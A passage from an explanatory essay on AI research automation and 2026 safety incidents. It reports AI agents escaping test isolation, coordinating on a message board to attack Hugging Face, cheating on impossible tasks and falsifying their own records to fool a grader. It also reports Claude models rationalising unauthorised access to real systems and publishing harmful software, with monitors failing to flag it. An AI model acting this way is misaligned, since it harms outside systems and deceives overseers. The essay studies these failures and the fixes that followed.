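| Expected damage r | If the dangers add up | If one start is as dangerous as two |
|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
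| Between ½ and 1 | Both start and both lose | Both start and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does |

The middle case in the second column is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by starting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. In the bottom right case, each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. An agreement would therefore be much easier to keep, since neither side would gain by breaking it. But if one side expects the other to start anyway, it may as well start too, because the danger is already there. The model treats starting as a single decision, but labs are automating their research gradually.

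Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta, prefer to keep people in the research permanently. Their 2025 paper, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, proposes building AI specifically to work with human researchers, from choosing problems to interpreting experiments. Developers would test how well AI collaborates and train it to improve, as they already do with coding. People would learn from the AI as it improved, and could steer the research at each step. Weston and Foerster think this would be faster and safer than leaving AI to improve itself, because people and AI are good at different things.

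No experiment backed the claim about speed when it was made, and Anthropic's trials give it mixed support. In the weak-to-strong trial, agents made faster progress when each received a different broad direction to explore, since otherwise they converged on a few ideas. But in the August trial, starting from an experienced researcher's specific idea made no difference. People may therefore contribute more by choosing problems and tests than by suggesting methods. As AI improves, keeping people involved in every step will probably slow the work more, so a company in a race would have a strong reason to stop doing it.

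### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known incident of 2026 occurred in July during a routine OpenAI test of how well several models could hack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but agents found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

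METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They divided up the work and appointed coordinators, and some sacrificed their own tasks to get information for the others.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents had already found a way to get the answers by cheating, but they believed an automated grader would check how they had reached those answers, so they looked for information that would help them fool it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the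 attack could not have improved their scores.

Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task, and some refused to take part. One hesitated over an unauthorised action, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval. Agents also studied ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. In the cases METR saw, the falsification was meant to deceive the grader rather than people, but investigators would have relied on the same records.

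OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. The security team fixed what it had found, and testing resumed. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which by the next day had connected OpenAI's agents to the attack.

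This partly supports Barak's view that with many copies of an AI, some would give themselves away. The agents left thousands of messages and often described their plans openly. But early signs help only if the people who see them understand them and can stop the work.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It isolated the model most responsible, paused a type of training for its latest models, and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold. It moved staff to safety and security, and now requires monitoring of reasoning during all such training and testing of its stronger models when they can use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

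These measures address the causes OpenAI identified, and they took time and money. But the delay doesn't seem to have been long, since researchers were testing GPT-6 Astra on physics problems by October.

### Claude's actions on real systems

Anthropic's incidents involved single agents rather than groups. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

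In July, Anthropic had described the three cases it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it thought it was in a simulation. After reviewing them further, Anthropic decided that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

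One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed this case because it also accepted Claude's reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues had feared a similar failure. Anthropic found no hidden goal or attempt to avoid oversight, but its first assessment was too reassuring, and an AI checker made the same mistake. Tests before the model's release had also given no warning of misalignment this severe.

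Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes some of the changes the company made in August. A new system watches for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Thirty percent is still high, but the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

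The fourth case dated from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the ones involved. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse. That is reassuring, but an AI reviewer could miss a case for the same reason the monitor would have. Anthropic also signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

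### Whether the warnings worked

The incidents prompted considerable action at the two companies. Both changed how they test models, disclosed embarrassing details and agreed to let METR investigate. Amodei also used the attack as a concrete example when he called for a slowdown in September. Newman had hoped that warnings would lead to global action, but so far the response has mostly been company policies and proposed laws.

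The companies were also slow to learn from smaller warning signs. OpenAI's staff had seen the message board more than a month before the attack, and Anthropic recognised misalignment in its own incidents only on a second look. If research moved several times faster, similar delays would let AI advance much further before anyone responded.

Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gives her own, much darker view of the incident in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent editing a test or reading an answer file. Compared with that, the attack felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then recruit later, more capable models and gradually gain control of the company's research.

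Her six-month forecast covers only the hidden operation, not the seizure of physical power that readers doubted could happen so soon. The larger uncertainty is whether agents would want to do this. The agents she studied were trying to pass a test and did not plan to deceive the company over the long term. "More than halfway" is her impression of how quickly the behaviour is getting worse, which no one has measured.

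Her concern about future warnings is harder to dismiss. Investigators could reconstruct the attack because the agents made little effort to hide it from people. More careful agents might leave no evidence, and a company might not publish what it found. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, METR had only six days on site, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

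METR wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Its investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic each required the company's consent.
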